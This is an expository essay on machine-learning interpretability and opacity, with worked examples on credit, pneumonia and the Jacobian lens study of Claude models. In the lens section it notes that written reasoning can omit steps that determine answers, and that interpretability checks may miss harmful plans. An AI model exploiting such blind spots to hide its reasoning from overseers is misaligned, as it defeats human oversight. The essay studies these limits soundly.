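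On this view, a statistic has an interpretation if it captures an intuitive idea and the relationship between the two is clear. Counterfactual explanations qualify because they show what would have to change for the model to make a different prediction. Bordt and colleagues deny that feature attributions generally qualify. Attribution methods are all supposed to measure feature importance, but their results differ so much that they cannot all be measuring the same thing.

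This last argument proves less than they suggest. The mean and the median of a set of incomes can differ widely, and both have a clear interpretation. Integrated gradients and plain gradients might likewise measure two different things, each worth knowing. Shapley values also have the kind of support that Bordt and colleagues recommend, a proof that only one method satisfies certain conditions. But the proof does not establish whether those conditions capture what a doctor or a loan officer means by "important".

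Bordt and colleagues' practical advice still holds despite this objection. Researchers who propose a method should name the specific question it answers. Users need training, just as they do for p-values, which even scientists often mistake for the probability that a hypothesis is true. Benchmarks can show how a method behaves but not what it means, just as comparing the median with the mean on many datasets wouldn't show what the median is for. Bordt and colleagues also doubt that any single statistic could capture an idea as broad as trust, a word that appears in the title of Ribeiro and colleagues' paper on LIME.

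## Methods that look inside the model or build a readable one

People who use LIME or SHAP rely on a summary of a model they can't read. To try to avoid this, developers can build an inherently interpretable model, or researchers can study a network's internal states to find out how it produces its outputs.

### Rudin's case for readable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that courts, hospitals and lenders should use inherently interpretable models instead of explaining opaque ones. An explanation that matched the original model exactly would make the model unnecessary, and any other explanation must be wrong in some cases. One that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case in ten, and users can't be sure which.

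Fleisher's comparison with idealised scientific models partly answers this, since an inexact explanation can still provide understanding. But a bank can replace its network, whereas physicists who idealise gases have to deal with the gases that exist. If a readable model predicts equally well, the bank has little reason to settle for an inexact explanation of an unreadable one.

Rudin also argues that an explanation can reproduce a model's predictions but misrepresent how the model produces them. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica approximated it with a linear model that included race, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so the linear model could have fitted the scores well even if COMPAS never used race.

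As an alternative to COMPAS, she presents a model that an algorithm called CORELS learned from records in Broward County, Florida. It predicts that a person will be arrested within two years if any of these rules applies:

1. The person is male and aged 18 to 20.
2. The person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences.
3. The person has more than three prior offences.

For everyone else, it predicts no arrest. Its error rates on the Florida data are similar to those of COMPAS, which needs more than 130 facts about each person. Rudin points out that long forms also make typing mistakes more likely. If each of 130 entries had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, about 73% of forms would contain at least one mistake.

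CORELS looks for the list of rules that minimises

share of training examples misclassified + λ · number of rules

With λ = 0.01, CORELS adds a rule only if the rule reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Checking every possible list could take far too long, so CORELS uses mathematical results to rule out most lists without checking them. It found the best list for the Florida data in under a minute.

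The Florida comparison is limited evidence about machine learning because experts designed COMPAS by hand. Rudin thinks COMPAS would be interpretable if its owner published it, so in Burrell's terms its opacity comes from secrecy. This secret and complicated score had no advantage over three rules, but that doesn't show that readable models can match neural networks.

### How to read an additive model

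A generalised additive model (GAM) is more flexible than a short list of rules. It gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results. Apart from a constant, it has the form that *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) gives:

g(y) = s₁(x₁) + s₂(x₂) + … + sₙ(xₙ)

Here y is the prediction and x₁ to xₙ are the features. Each sⱼ is a shape function, a smooth curve fitted to the training data. The link function g puts the prediction on a scale where contributions can be added. For a probability p, g is often the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), because a sum can be any number but a probability must lie between 0 and 1.

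Suppose Anna's bank replaced its network with an additive model that used three facts:

| Part of the model | Anna's value | Contribution to the log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | – | −1.00 |
| Income | 20,000 euros | +0.80 |
| Missed payments | 2 | +1.30 |
| Years at current address | 1 | +0.25 |
| Total | – | 1.35 |

A total of 1.35 corresponds to a risk of 1/(1 + e^−1.35) = 0.794, the same score as before. To understand the model as a whole, the loan officer looks at three graphs. The income curve might fall in a straight line from 1.2 at 10,000 euros to 0 at 40,000 and then stay flat. The officer would see at once that income above 40,000 euros makes no difference, and could also work out how much more Anna would have had to earn. She needs a score of 0.7 or less, which means a total of about 0.85 or less, so an income of about 32,600 euros would have been enough. These answers are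 exact because the graphs are the model, whereas a LIME explanation only approximates the model it explains.

A sum of separate curves can't represent interactions, such as the one between age and oxygen in the hospital's formula, so Caruana and colleagues added terms for pairs of features. A 2025 survey, also titled *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, reports that such terms make additive models substantially more accurate and keep them interpretable. But 40 features form 780 pairs, so developers have to be selective to keep the model readable. The survey adds that additive models are harder to interpret when there are more than two possible outcomes.

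The curves can also be misleading. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, describe several ways that different curves can fit the same data, and urge caution in calling such models interpretable or suitable for safety-critical uses. Suppose every applicant's rent is exactly a third of their income. A model could then attribute the effect entirely to income, entirely to rent, or partly to each, and make the same predictions for every applicant. If the bank's model attributed it all to income, the loan officer could read the model's graphs correctly but would be wrong to conclude from them that income matters and rent doesn't.

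### Simple models that people can't grasp

In *ML interpretability*, Räz (2024) asks why people can understand such models. He focuses on *functional interpretability*, which is understanding the function from inputs to outputs, and sets aside the model's inner workings and whether the function represents the world accurately. People understand a function to the extent that they grasp it, for instance by picturing its shape or anticipating how a change in the input affects the output.

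Linear models and decision trees are both readable, but for different reasons. In a linear model, each weight gives the strength of one feature's effect, and the same change in a feature has the same effect for everyone. A decision tree has neither property, but people can picture it as dividing all possible inputs into boxes, each with its own prediction. An additive model is in between. Its features' contributions still add up, but the effect of a change can depend on the feature's starting value, so an extra 1,000 euros may matter a great deal for a poor applicant and not at all for a rich one.

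Räz concludes that no single property makes models interpretable, though we can say fairly clearly what makes a particular kind of model interpretable. A simple form is not enough, because linear models become harder to grasp as the number of features grows, even for someone who fully understands how linear models work. Very large decision trees are hard to grasp too.

### Whether readability costs accuracy

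Many researchers assume that more readable models are less accurate. DARPA's call for proposals for its XAI programme included a chart showing this trade-off. Rudin objects that the chart had no units and was not based on any data. She calls it a myth that the trade-off is necessary, particularly for data in tables with meaningful features such as income or age.

Rudin's most relevant evidence for Anna's case comes from a 2018 contest run by the credit-scoring company FICO. Entrants were supposed to predict defaults with a black box and then explain it. One team submitted an interpretable additive model instead and won a prize, and she reports that interpretable models performed as well as black boxes on these data. In an earlier project, she helped to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. The algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on a fixed dataset. Her team gained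 more from interpreting the results, which revealed errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data had been generated.

*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites a study by Hand in which simple models often achieved more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones across a large collection of datasets. This only partly supports Rudin, because the remaining few per cent could matter a great deal in applications such as cancer screening.

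Rudin also offers a theoretical reason to expect accurate readable models. She uses the term *Rashomon set* for all the models that predict nearly as well as the best one. Since data are limited, this set is often large and varied, so it probably contains a readable model. As evidence, she points out that very different algorithms often perform about equally well on the same data. But this doesn't guarantee that a readable model exists, and finding one may take a lot of computing time and expert knowledge.

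The case for readable models is weaker when the features mean nothing individually, as with pixels or raw measurements from a particle detector. In the experiment by Baldi and colleagues, deep networks did much better than the alternatives when given only low-level quantities. Developers can narrow such a gap by constructing better features, but Lipton has warned that a linear model's heavily processed inputs may be hard to understand.

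For images, Rudin recommends making part of a neural network readable. Her colleagues built networks that recognise a bird by comparing parts of the picture with parts of training images, such as the head or throat of a clay-colored sparrow. The networks add up the similarities to reach an answer, and they were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they came from. These comparisons are more informative than a map of important pixels, but the networks learn their own measure of similarity, so a viewer can see that two throats were matched without knowing whether the match was based on colour, texture or something else.

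The evidence seems strong enough to justify trying a readable model first for credit, bail and similar decisions. Rudin suggests that regulators could ban black boxes wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists or, less strictly, require companies to report how well interpretable models perform. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) likewise considers building interpretable models more promising for medicine than either post-hoc explanation or relying on a model's record of success. This doesn't help people who need to understand a large language model, because nobody has built a readable model that can do the same work.

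### Concept probes

Researchers who study a network from the inside usually examine its *activations*, the numbers its neurons produce for a particular input, such as an applicant or a sentence. These change with each input, while the weights stay fixed after training. In early image classifiers, some neurons seemed to respond to a single recognisable property, such as red or a vertical edge. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, explain that matching single neurons to single properties rarely works for larger networks. Many researchers now think that such networks represent a property as a *direction*, a pattern across many neurons, and that one neuron takes part in many such patterns.

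Researchers use a concept probe to look for the direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a chosen concept. One simple method is to subtract the average activations for inputs without the concept from the average for inputs with it. Suppose two neurons in the bank's network average 3 and 2 for applicants with irregular incomes, and 1 and 1 for the rest. The difference, (2, 1), is the direction. To test a new applicant whose activations are 2.5 and 2, the researcher computes 2 × 2.5 + 1 × 2 = 7. The two group averages score 8 and 3, and 7 is above their midpoint of 5.5, so the probe classifies the income as irregular.

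A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the concept, but the network may not use that information. A probe for irregular income might also be detecting self-employment instead, if most applicants with irregular incomes are self-employed.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder searches for directions without a list of concepts chosen in advance. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild the activations of the first from a few ingredients at a time. For one set of activations x, it computes

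fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

and its training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

Each dᵢ is a direction of length 1, called a feature, and fᵢ is its strength for this input. There are m features, usually far more than there are numbers in x. The weights wᵢ and bias bᵢ determine when a feature becomes active, and ReLU keeps its strength from being negative. The reconstruction x̂ is a constant c plus the active features. The first part of the loss is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between x and x̂. The second penalises using many features, and λ determines how heavily.

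Suppose x is (2, 2) and the available directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). The autoencoder could rebuild x from the first two with strengths of 2 each, or from the third alone with a strength of 2.83. Both reconstructions are accurate, but the penalty is 4λ for the first and 2.83λ for the second, so training favours the single feature. Researchers then label each feature, for example "Golden Gate Bridge", by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly.

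The resulting features depend partly on the researchers' settings. Williams and colleagues describe *feature splitting*, in which different settings produce more or fewer features. A small autoencoder might have one feature for bridges, while a larger one has several for particular bridges. Researchers have no principled way to decide which version is right.

### Changing activations to test causes

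To find out whether a network uses a direction, researchers can change the network's activations as it runs and see whether the output changes. *Ablation* removes the part of the activations that lies along the direction. *Steering* adds to that part, so the activations h become h + αv, where v is the direction and α is the amount added. *Patching* replaces some of the activations with those from another input, or exchanges one concept for another.

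Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, used all of these on Anthropic's Claude models. For each token, a language model keeps a long list of numbers that every layer reads and updates. After the last layer, a fixed matrix W turns this list into a score for every token the model could write next. Gurnee and colleagues wanted to know which words the numbers in a middle layer dispose the model to write. For each layer they calculated

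J = average of ∂h_final(t′)/∂h(t)

where h(t) is the list of numbers in that layer at position t in the text, and h_final(t′) is the final list at the same or a later position t′. Like a gradient explanation, J describes how a small change would affect the output. But it is an average over many positions in 1,000 texts, so it captures a general tendency to produce a word and not the word's role in one sentence. Applying J and then W to a middle layer's numbers gives a ranked list of tokens. They call this method the Jacobian lens. It also assigns every token a direction in each layer.

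One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers, the lens showed "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues then measured how far the activations extended along the directions for "spider" and "ant" and swapped the two values. They changed nothing else, and the model's top answer went from 8 to 6.

The "spider" direction might have contained some of the answer "8", so the researchers also swapped the answers directly. The spider swap took effect about 17% earlier in the network than the answer swap, which suggests that the model first works out the animal and then its number of legs.

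They also built probes for hidden steps like "spider" without using the lens. They split each probe into a part that a few lens directions could reproduce and a remainder. The first part accounted for only about 10 to 15% of the probe's variance, but swapping it had much more effect than swapping the remainder.

| What they swapped | Trials | Swaps that produced the expected new answer |
|---|---|---|
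| A hidden step, using lens directions | 50 prompts | 54% in Haiku 4.5, 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 |
| The lens part of a probe | 90 prompts | 61% |
| The remainder of the probe | 90 prompts | 28%, or 6% with the lens part held fixed |
| A country, month, animal or number, across 16 kinds of question | 192 swaps | 76 swaps, or 101 at double strength |

Another experiment confirms that a model can contain information without using it for a given task. Gurnee and colleagues swapped the directions for "Spanish" and "French" while the model read a Spanish passage. The model then named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The lens showed "Spanish" in both tasks, so anyone who only read the activations would have missed that only the first task depended on it.

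Finally, they removed the ten strongest lens directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to write. In the heaviest version, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, but the model could still classify sentiment and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before. Performance on maths problems fell much less when the model wrote out its working. Still, a language model's written reasoning does not reliably show how it reached an answer, because steps that never appear in the text, such as "spider", can determine that answer.

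### How much these methods leave unexplained

These experiments are better evidence than a saliency map that merely looks reasonable, because researchers predict what a specific change will do and then make that change. The experiments still explain only part of the computation. The lens directions account for at most 10% of the variance in the activations, and most features that sparse autoencoders find lie outside them. In the first third of the network, the lens shows little that people can interpret. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether those layers contain nothing the model could put into words or the lens fails to detect what is there.

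Swaps worked best for countries. They worked poorly for number words, perhaps because the model handles small numbers outside the lens directions or represents them in directions that don't match single tokens. The lens has no direction for a phrase such as "prompt injection", only for its separate words. It also doesn't show how concepts relate to each other, so a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show that the spider has eight legs.

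Gurnee and colleagues therefore do not claim that checking the lens would be enough to catch harmful plans, since a well-practised behaviour might bypass these directions. They also work for the company whose models they studied. The paper did receive some outside scrutiny, and the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) write in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that it changed partly in response to their questions. They were involved because the paper compares the lens directions to a theory of conscious access in the brain, though it takes no position on whether Claude has experiences.

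### The case for mechanistic explanation

In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) argue that society needs mechanistic interpretability research because methods such as LIME and counterfactuals answer only narrow questions. They adopt Humphreys' definition of opacity and take its "epistemically relevant elements" to be the stable patterns that produce a system's behaviour and matter to a person's aims. Since nobody designed these patterns in a trained network, Kästner and Crook want researchers to study the network as biologists study an organism, by dividing it into functional parts, locating those parts and experimenting on them.

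CLIP, a model that matches images with text, classified an apple as a phone if someone stuck a label saying "phone" on it. A saliency map could highlight the label but not explain why CLIP relied on it. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which explains the mistake and lets people predict similar ones.

Kästner and Crook want *holistic* explanations, which cover a network's entire functional organisation. They distinguish these from global explanations, which may be only a graph of how one feature affects the output on average. The CLIP example supports looking inside a network, but it doesn't show that people need a holistic explanation, since a discovery about some of the neurons was enough. That matters because a holistic explanation of a large model is a long way off. Kästner and Crook say this research may take much more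 time and labour than applying existing XAI methods.

Partial results can still reduce opacity. Knowing that Claude identifies the animal before it works out how many legs the animal has gives some functional transparency in Creel's sense. This knowledge may also reduce what Boge calls w-opacity by revealing something the network has learned.

Williams and colleagues agree that researchers should look for mechanisms, but question the assumption that a network has one true set of parts. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs and cells, and none of these is the only correct level. Feature splitting may therefore be less of a failure than researchers often think, since broad features could be useful for one purpose and narrow ones for another. Some divisions are still better than others, and Williams and colleagues would judge each by how well it helps people understand causes, predict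 behaviour and intervene.

They also reject a sharp contrast between studying a network's behaviour and studying its mechanism. CLIP's mistake with the apple is a behaviour for researchers to explain, and a pattern of similar mistakes can help them choose between possible mechanisms.

### Whose label is it?

Researchers use "feature" both for a direction inside a network and for the thing in the world it supposedly represents. Williams and colleagues recommend keeping these apart, as philosophers do when they distinguish the *vehicle* of a representation from its *content*. An experiment may show that a direction exists and affects the output without showing whether the researcher's label describes its content.

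Suppose a sparse autoencoder trained on the bank's network finds a feature that is most active for applicants with irregular incomes. One engineer might label it "irregular income", while another, looking at the same applicants, might choose "self-employed" or "foolhardy". The label could also fit the strongest examples but be wrong about weaker ones. And if what a feature represents depends on its effects as well as its causes, nobody can confirm the label by looking only at the applicants who activate it.

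The Jacobian lens leaves less to the researcher's judgement, because it labels a direction with the words that the direction makes the model more likely to write. The France swaps also support the label "France". The same change from "France" to "China" makes the model give China's capital, language and continent, so "France" is a much better label for the original direction than, say, "Paris".

Even after a successful swap, several labels may fit the same direction. The change from 8 legs to 6 doesn't show that the first direction means "spider" rather than "arachnid", since scorpions also have eight legs. Researchers could narrow down the labels with questions that have different answers for spiders and scorpions, such as whether the animal has pincers. The bank's additive model avoids most of this difficulty because people decided what "income" meant before training.

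## Opacity between the model and the world

Even if researchers could label every direction in the bank's network correctly, they would still need evidence that what it has learned is true of borrowers in general. Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that a lack of such evidence, more than the models' opacity, keeps scientists from understanding the world through machine learning.

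### Schelling's segregated board

Sullivan begins with a model that is easy to follow. In 1971 Thomas Schelling asked whether individual preferences alone, without institutional racism, could segregate neighbourhoods. He put two kinds of coins on a checkerboard and left some squares empty. A coin stayed where it was if at least 30% of its neighbours were of its own kind, and otherwise moved to the nearest empty square. A coin with eight neighbours therefore needed at least three of its own kind to stay. Schelling repeated this until no coin had to move. The board ended up segregated, even though the rule allows every coin to stay among neighbours that are mostly of the other kind.

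The rule explains how the model works. If the coins stand for people and the empty squares for vacant homes, the model also shows how segregation could arise from fairly mild preferences. Philosophers call this a how-possibly explanation. A how-actually explanation of why real cities are segregated requires evidence that residents move because of such preferences. There was none when Schelling published his model, but Clark found some limited evidence when testing it about two decades later. If institutional racism had turned out to cause all segregation, Schelling would have described a possible cause that never operated.

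Sullivan calls a lack of evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon *link uncertainty*. Researchers reduce it by studying the world, not by looking more closely at the coins in Schelling's segregation model. It makes no difference whether they run that model on a checkerboard, a Go board or a computer, or which coin moves first. Similarly, a climate scientist whose program computes 7! = 5,040 does not need to know whether the computer keeps a running product or works backwards from 7 to 1. Sullivan calls such hidden details implementation black boxes. They matter if someone asks about the implementation itself, or if they change the result.

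She accepts one exception, a model that is a black box at the highest level. Such a model gives us little understanding unless we already know what it computes, as with factorials. If all we knew about Schelling's model was that mixed boards go in and segregated boards come out, for example, we would not know which preference to look for in real cities.

### Three networks with different links

Sullivan argues that neural networks aren't black boxes at the highest level, because developers know how they trained and tested the networks, and methods such as saliency maps give a rough idea of which features matter. She then compares three networks that she considers equally opaque.

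The network with the least link uncertainty recognises melanoma, a skin cancer, in photographs. Its developers reported that it outperformed dermatologists. Doctors have extensive evidence linking a mole's appearance to cancer, and they use appearance to decide which moles to examine further. Sullivan therefore thinks the network can help doctors understand why a particular mole needs a biopsy. It may also find new visual patterns for them to investigate. Its developers trained it mainly on pictures of white skin, so these benefits apply only to some patients.

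Deep Patient, developed at Mount Sinai in New York, has more link uncertainty. Its developers trained it on the records of more than 700,000 patients and tested it on 76,214 of them, for 78 medical problems. Accuracy rose by 15%, and the network was surprisingly good at predicting schizophrenia. But it had trouble with diabetes without complications, which should have been easy. The developers suspected that this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had a test does little to distinguish one patient from another. This suggests that the network relies partly on doctors' decisions to order tests, as well as on signs of disease. Sullivan concludes that Deep Patient shows that many diseases can be predicted from past records, but not why a particular patient falls ill. Clinical trials or long-term studies of the patterns it found could reduce the uncertainty.

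The third network predicts sexual orientation from photographs on dating websites, and Sullivan describes its link uncertainty as vast. Given five photographs each of a gay man and a heterosexual man, it correctly identified the gay man 91% of the time; for women, the figure was 83%. Its developers, Wang and Kosinski, took this as support for a theory that prenatal hormones influence both facial features and sexual orientation. But they acknowledged that the network also used grooming and the way people pose for dating profiles, which have nothing to do with prenatal hormones. All the people pictured were white Americans, and the data represented orientation as fixed and either gay or straight. Other research also provides evidence against the theory or against a relation between facial features and orientation.

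"Uncertainty" is slightly misleading in this last case, because Sullivan defines link uncertainty as a lack of *supporting* evidence. A model therefore has high link uncertainty even when scientists are fairly sure the link doesn't exist.

The comparison is good evidence that the link matters, but weaker evidence that opacity does not, because all three networks are equally opaque by Sullivan's own account. Testing whether opacity limits understanding would require comparing readable and unreadable models with equally strong links. One could also object that in the melanoma case, the understanding comes from dermatology and the network adds only predictions. Sullivan replies to a general version of this objection that a model can still help to explain a phenomenon after researchers have established the link. She adds that even if models are only temporary tools, people need not know how they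 work to understand the phenomenon better.

### Asthma and pneumonia

A well-known medical case shows what can go wrong when the link is missing. In *How Values Shape the Machine Learning Opacity Problem*, Sullivan discusses a project that Cooper and colleagues described in 1997 and Caruana and colleagues revisited in 2015. The researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and let the others recover at home. A neural network made the most accurate predictions.

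The researchers also trained a more readable, rule-based model on the same data. It learned that patients with asthma had a very low risk of dying. This was a real pattern in the records, but it existed because hospitals placed these patients in intensive care immediately, and the treatment saved many of them.

In a hypothetical example, 1,000 pneumonia patients have asthma. All go to intensive care, where 50 (5%) die, but 200 (20%) would die if they were sent home instead. Of 10,000 patients without asthma, who stay on ordinary wards, 1,000 (10%) die. A model trained on these records will associate asthma with half the risk of death. It will do well when tested on other patients from the same hospitals, because they received the same care. But if the hospitals used it to decide whom to send home, they would send home the patients with asthma, and 150 more of them would die.

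Cooper and colleagues had assumed that patients with a very low risk of dying in hospital would also have a very low risk at home, but patients with asthma are an exception. As far as Sullivan knows, nobody applied explanation methods to the neural network itself. The researchers inferred that the network had probably learned the same pattern as the rules, and decided not to use the network. They could have dealt with asthma by admitting every patient who had it, but nobody knew what other patterns of this kind the network might contain.

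A perfectly faithful explanation of the network would not have corrected the mistake. In the hospital formula used earlier to compare explanation methods, asthma lowers the estimated risk, and LIME, Shapley values and gradients all show this correctly. A doctor could understand the model from these explanations and still wrongly conclude that asthma protects people from pneumonia.

The case doesn't entirely support Sullivan, though. The fault lay in the link between the data and the decision to send patients home, as her account implies, but the researchers discovered it by reading a model. To recognise the danger, they had to know what the rules contained and how hospitals treat asthma. With only the network, they might have seen its high accuracy and missed the problem.

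### Whether the network contains an explanation

Räz and Beisbart (2022), in *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning*, reply that Sullivan's claim depends on what she means by understanding. If she means understanding in a weak sense, they find the claim tenable but not very interesting. If she means explanatory understanding, or understanding why something happens, they think our poor understanding of neural networks does limit what we can understand with them.

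Beisbart (2025), in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, develops this objection. One of his examples is a set of networks that Weyn and colleagues trained to forecast four weather variables, including the temperature two metres above the ground, for the whole globe. They used almost no knowledge of meteorology, yet the forecasts were only slightly worse than those of a leading European model. Suppose a scientist uses a network of this kind and correctly predicts a thunderstorm. Beisbart asks whether the scientist now understands why the storm occurred. Drawing on several theories of understanding, he sets conditions that amount to the following:

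- There must be an explanation, which is an argument that leads to the storm, leaves out irrelevant information and contains something like a law, a cause or a mechanism.
- The explanation must be at least roughly correct.
- The scientist must accept it and have good reason to.
- The scientist must be able to use it, for example to work out what would have happened if the air had been drier.

The network's forecast can itself be written as an argument:

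1. At noon, the temperature, pressure and other inputs had the values x.
2. The values in the evening depend on the values at noon in the way described by the network's function f.
3. Therefore, the values in the evening will be f(x).

The second step is the problem, because a scientist who knows only how to train and run the network can't tell whether the function breaks down into laws about how air moves or summarises correlations in past weather. The scientist therefore has no explanation to accept or use.

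A traditional weather simulation is often as opaque as a network in Humphreys' sense, but its programmers built it on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move and explain much besides the weather. Scientists therefore know that the simulation contains an explanation. They cannot describe what a network does in terms of the weather, which is a different problem from being unable to check every step.

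Beisbart concludes that low link uncertainty isn't enough, because scientists might have excellent evidence that a network tracks correlations in the weather and still not know whether it contains an explanation. If it contains a possible explanation, they also need to know whether that explanation is the actual one. He allows that Sullivan might count this question as part of link uncertainty.

One apparent counterexample is a network that Lemos and colleagues trained on planetary orbits. They looked for a simple formula that matched its internal calculations and found Newton's law of gravitation. But they had already built Newton's second and third laws into the network, along with a structure in which each connection stood for a force between two bodies. Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out". Most scientists who train a network do not start with such a framework.

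### How much of the model people must know

A defender of Sullivan could reply that Beisbart has read her definition too loosely. In her original paper, the evidence for a link must connect the causes or dependencies in the model with those in the world. Evidence of a mere correlation would then not be enough to make link uncertainty low for someone who wants to know about causes. This seems fair, but researchers would have to find out which dependencies the model relies on, which requires learning something about the model.

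Sullivan seems to accept this. In her later chapter, she writes that people need to know the higher-level features a model relies on, but not its inner details, and that existing interpretability techniques provide enough information. Her remaining disagreement with Beisbart is therefore partly about how good these techniques are. For now, the tests of faithfulness support Beisbart more, because common methods often identify different features as the most important.

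Beisbart also concedes that scientists can easily learn from networks how parts of a phenomenon are connected, even if the networks don't explain it. By running a model many times, scientists can also find information to use in an explanation. Knüsel and Baumberger did this with a random forest trained to reproduce changes in the Earth's average temperature. The model reproduced the observed warming only when they included the effects of human emissions. If the model is accurate, this suggests that human emissions are at least a partial cause of the warming. Beisbart thinks researchers could do the same with neural networks without knowing in detail how they work inside.

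The method is safe only if changing one input does not also change some other cause that is missing from the model. Researchers can be sure of this only if they already know a lot about the phenomenon. In the pneumonia records, patients with asthma received different treatment from those without it, so anyone who compared the model's predictions with and without asthma would conclude that asthma protects people.

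Crook and Kästner, in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, apply a position close to Sullivan's to neuroscience. They agree that neural networks are hard to understand, but reject the worry that scientists who use them to study the brain are exchanging one black box for another. They see no basic trade-off between predicting the brain's behaviour and understanding it. This fits their support for mechanistic interpretability, since a network that is opaque today may not stay opaque once researchers study it.

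### Causes, mechanisms and laws

Facchini and Termine agree with Sullivan that a model can be a problem for scientists because of its relation to the world. They use the term *link opacity* for cases where a model doesn't give scientists enough information about what is relevant to explaining, predicting and controlling a phenomenon. They note its resemblance to link uncertainty and divide link opacity into three kinds.

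*Causal opacity* concerns the questions a model can answer. Facchini and Termine use a hierarchy developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which applies to the invented pneumonia patients as follows:

| Level | General question | Question about pneumonia | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | What if I see x? | How likely is a patient with asthma to die under the usual care? | 5% |
| Intervention | What if I do x? | How likely is such a patient to die if we send them home? | 20% |
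| Counterfactual | What if I had done x? | Would this patient, who died at home, have survived in intensive care? | Depends on the patient |

The records contain only the first answer. To get the others, researchers need assumptions about what causes what, which they often draw as a diagram. In this case, the diagram would show that asthma leads to intensive care, which prevents deaths. Doctors could draw it because they knew how their hospitals worked. The kind of "counterfactual explanation" that Wachter and colleagues propose does not answer the third question, because it is about the model, not the patient.

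*Opacity of mechanisms* is a lack of information about the parts and activities that produce a phenomenon. For example, a biologist might want to know how asthma and an infection affect the same lungs. To find out, scientists usually divide the process into simpler activities and try to locate each one in some part of the body. Facchini and Termine argue that this requires hypotheses, which scientists can't derive directly from observational data.

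*Opacity of laws* affects only some laws. A machine-learning system could easily discover Charles's law, which relates the volume of a gas to its temperature, because scientists can measure both. Gauss's law relates electric charge to the electric field, which nobody can observe directly. Physicists introduced the field as a theoretical idea to explain how particles act on each other at a distance. Facchini and Termine think machine-learning systems cannot introduce such ideas, because doing so requires imagining something beyond the data.

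The planetary network fits their argument, since people supplied the idea of a force and the network only estimated its values. But their claim is plausible mainly for models trained on measurements. A large language model has also learned from texts full of hypotheses about causes and unobservable things, so showing that it can't propose new hypotheses of this kind would need a separate argument.

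Link opacity is also unusual because it can exist even when nothing is hidden. The hospital's formula contains no information about intensive care, so nobody could learn about intensive care by examining the formula more closely. Link opacity also differs from link uncertainty. A study of patients treated at home could settle whether the formula's predictions apply to them, which would reduce doctors' uncertainty about the link, but the formula would still contain no information about treatment.

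### What the model's contents mean

Facchini and Termine use *semantic opacity* for a problem inside the model, where people can't give a usable meaning to what it has learned or how it reasons. There may be no interpretation of the model, or there may be one that a particular person can't understand or that doesn't suit that person's purpose.

*Content opacity* concerns the information a model stores. In a rule-based system, symbols stand for things such as patients or diseases, so each rule has a meaning. Training a neural network sets its weights to values that make the prediction error small, whether or not those values stand for anything. *Inferential opacity* concerns the steps from input to output. A doctor can follow an inference from "low oxygen" to "high risk", but a neural network reaches its output through steps such as multiplying a neuron's output by 0.37, which don't correspond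 to steps in any medical argument.

Inferential opacity sounds like Søgaard's inference-opacity, but a model can have one without the other. His Naive Bayes classifier with a million parameters is inference-opaque because of its size, but every step has a meaning, so it isn't inferentially opaque in Facchini and Termine's sense.

The conference abstract *Automated Discoveries, Understanding, and Semantic Opacity* (2022) uses "semantic opacity" differently, to describe a problem in interpreting the output of unsupervised models. Scientists have to translate this output into scientific concepts. The output is semantically opaque when the translation depends on theoretical assumptions about the same subject that the model should help them investigate. This is most likely in exploratory research, where scientists have little theory to guide them.

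Suppose researchers use k-means to group patients by their blood test results, and one group matches no known disease. It might be a new disease, two diseases mixed together, or an effect of how one laboratory handles its samples. To tell which, the researchers need ideas about which differences in blood matter medically, but they ran the program because they lacked such ideas. According to the abstract, XAI methods are not well suited to this problem. That seems right in this example, because the researchers could learn exactly which measurements put a patient in the group and still not know what the group was.

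Humphreys' *representational opacity* is closer to Facchini and Termine's sense. He developed the concept with Alvarado in *Big Data, Thick Mediation, and Representational Opacity* (Alvarado and Humphreys, 2017) and later applied it to deep networks. Ratti explains that it covers both how a network builds its representations and what they refer to. Humphreys describes these representations as implicit, because people need a further inference to identify what they refer to and often don't know how to make it. They are also distributed across many neurons, unlike the variables of most scientific models.

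Ratti gives an example from psychiatry. Experts who prepare brain scans for a model may choose to measure the thickness of the cortex, which they know how to interpret. A network that works directly on the scans constructs its own quantities, which may mean nothing to a psychiatrist. Alvarado and Humphreys wonder whether some such representations are "permanently unknowable" because they don't match any familiar concept.

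Ratti thinks Humphreys exaggerates how much scientists lose. In cancer research, a biologist who wants to explain a tumour must match parts of the model to genes or processes in the cell, and match the relations between them. This becomes harder as models get larger, though larger models often predict better. But if a biologist only wants to sort tumours into types, clinical and laboratory tests can show whether the types are stable and useful without anyone knowing how the model represents them. Ratti also warns that scientists who rely on such models may drift towards prediction and away from explaining mechanisms, because the models are good at prediction.

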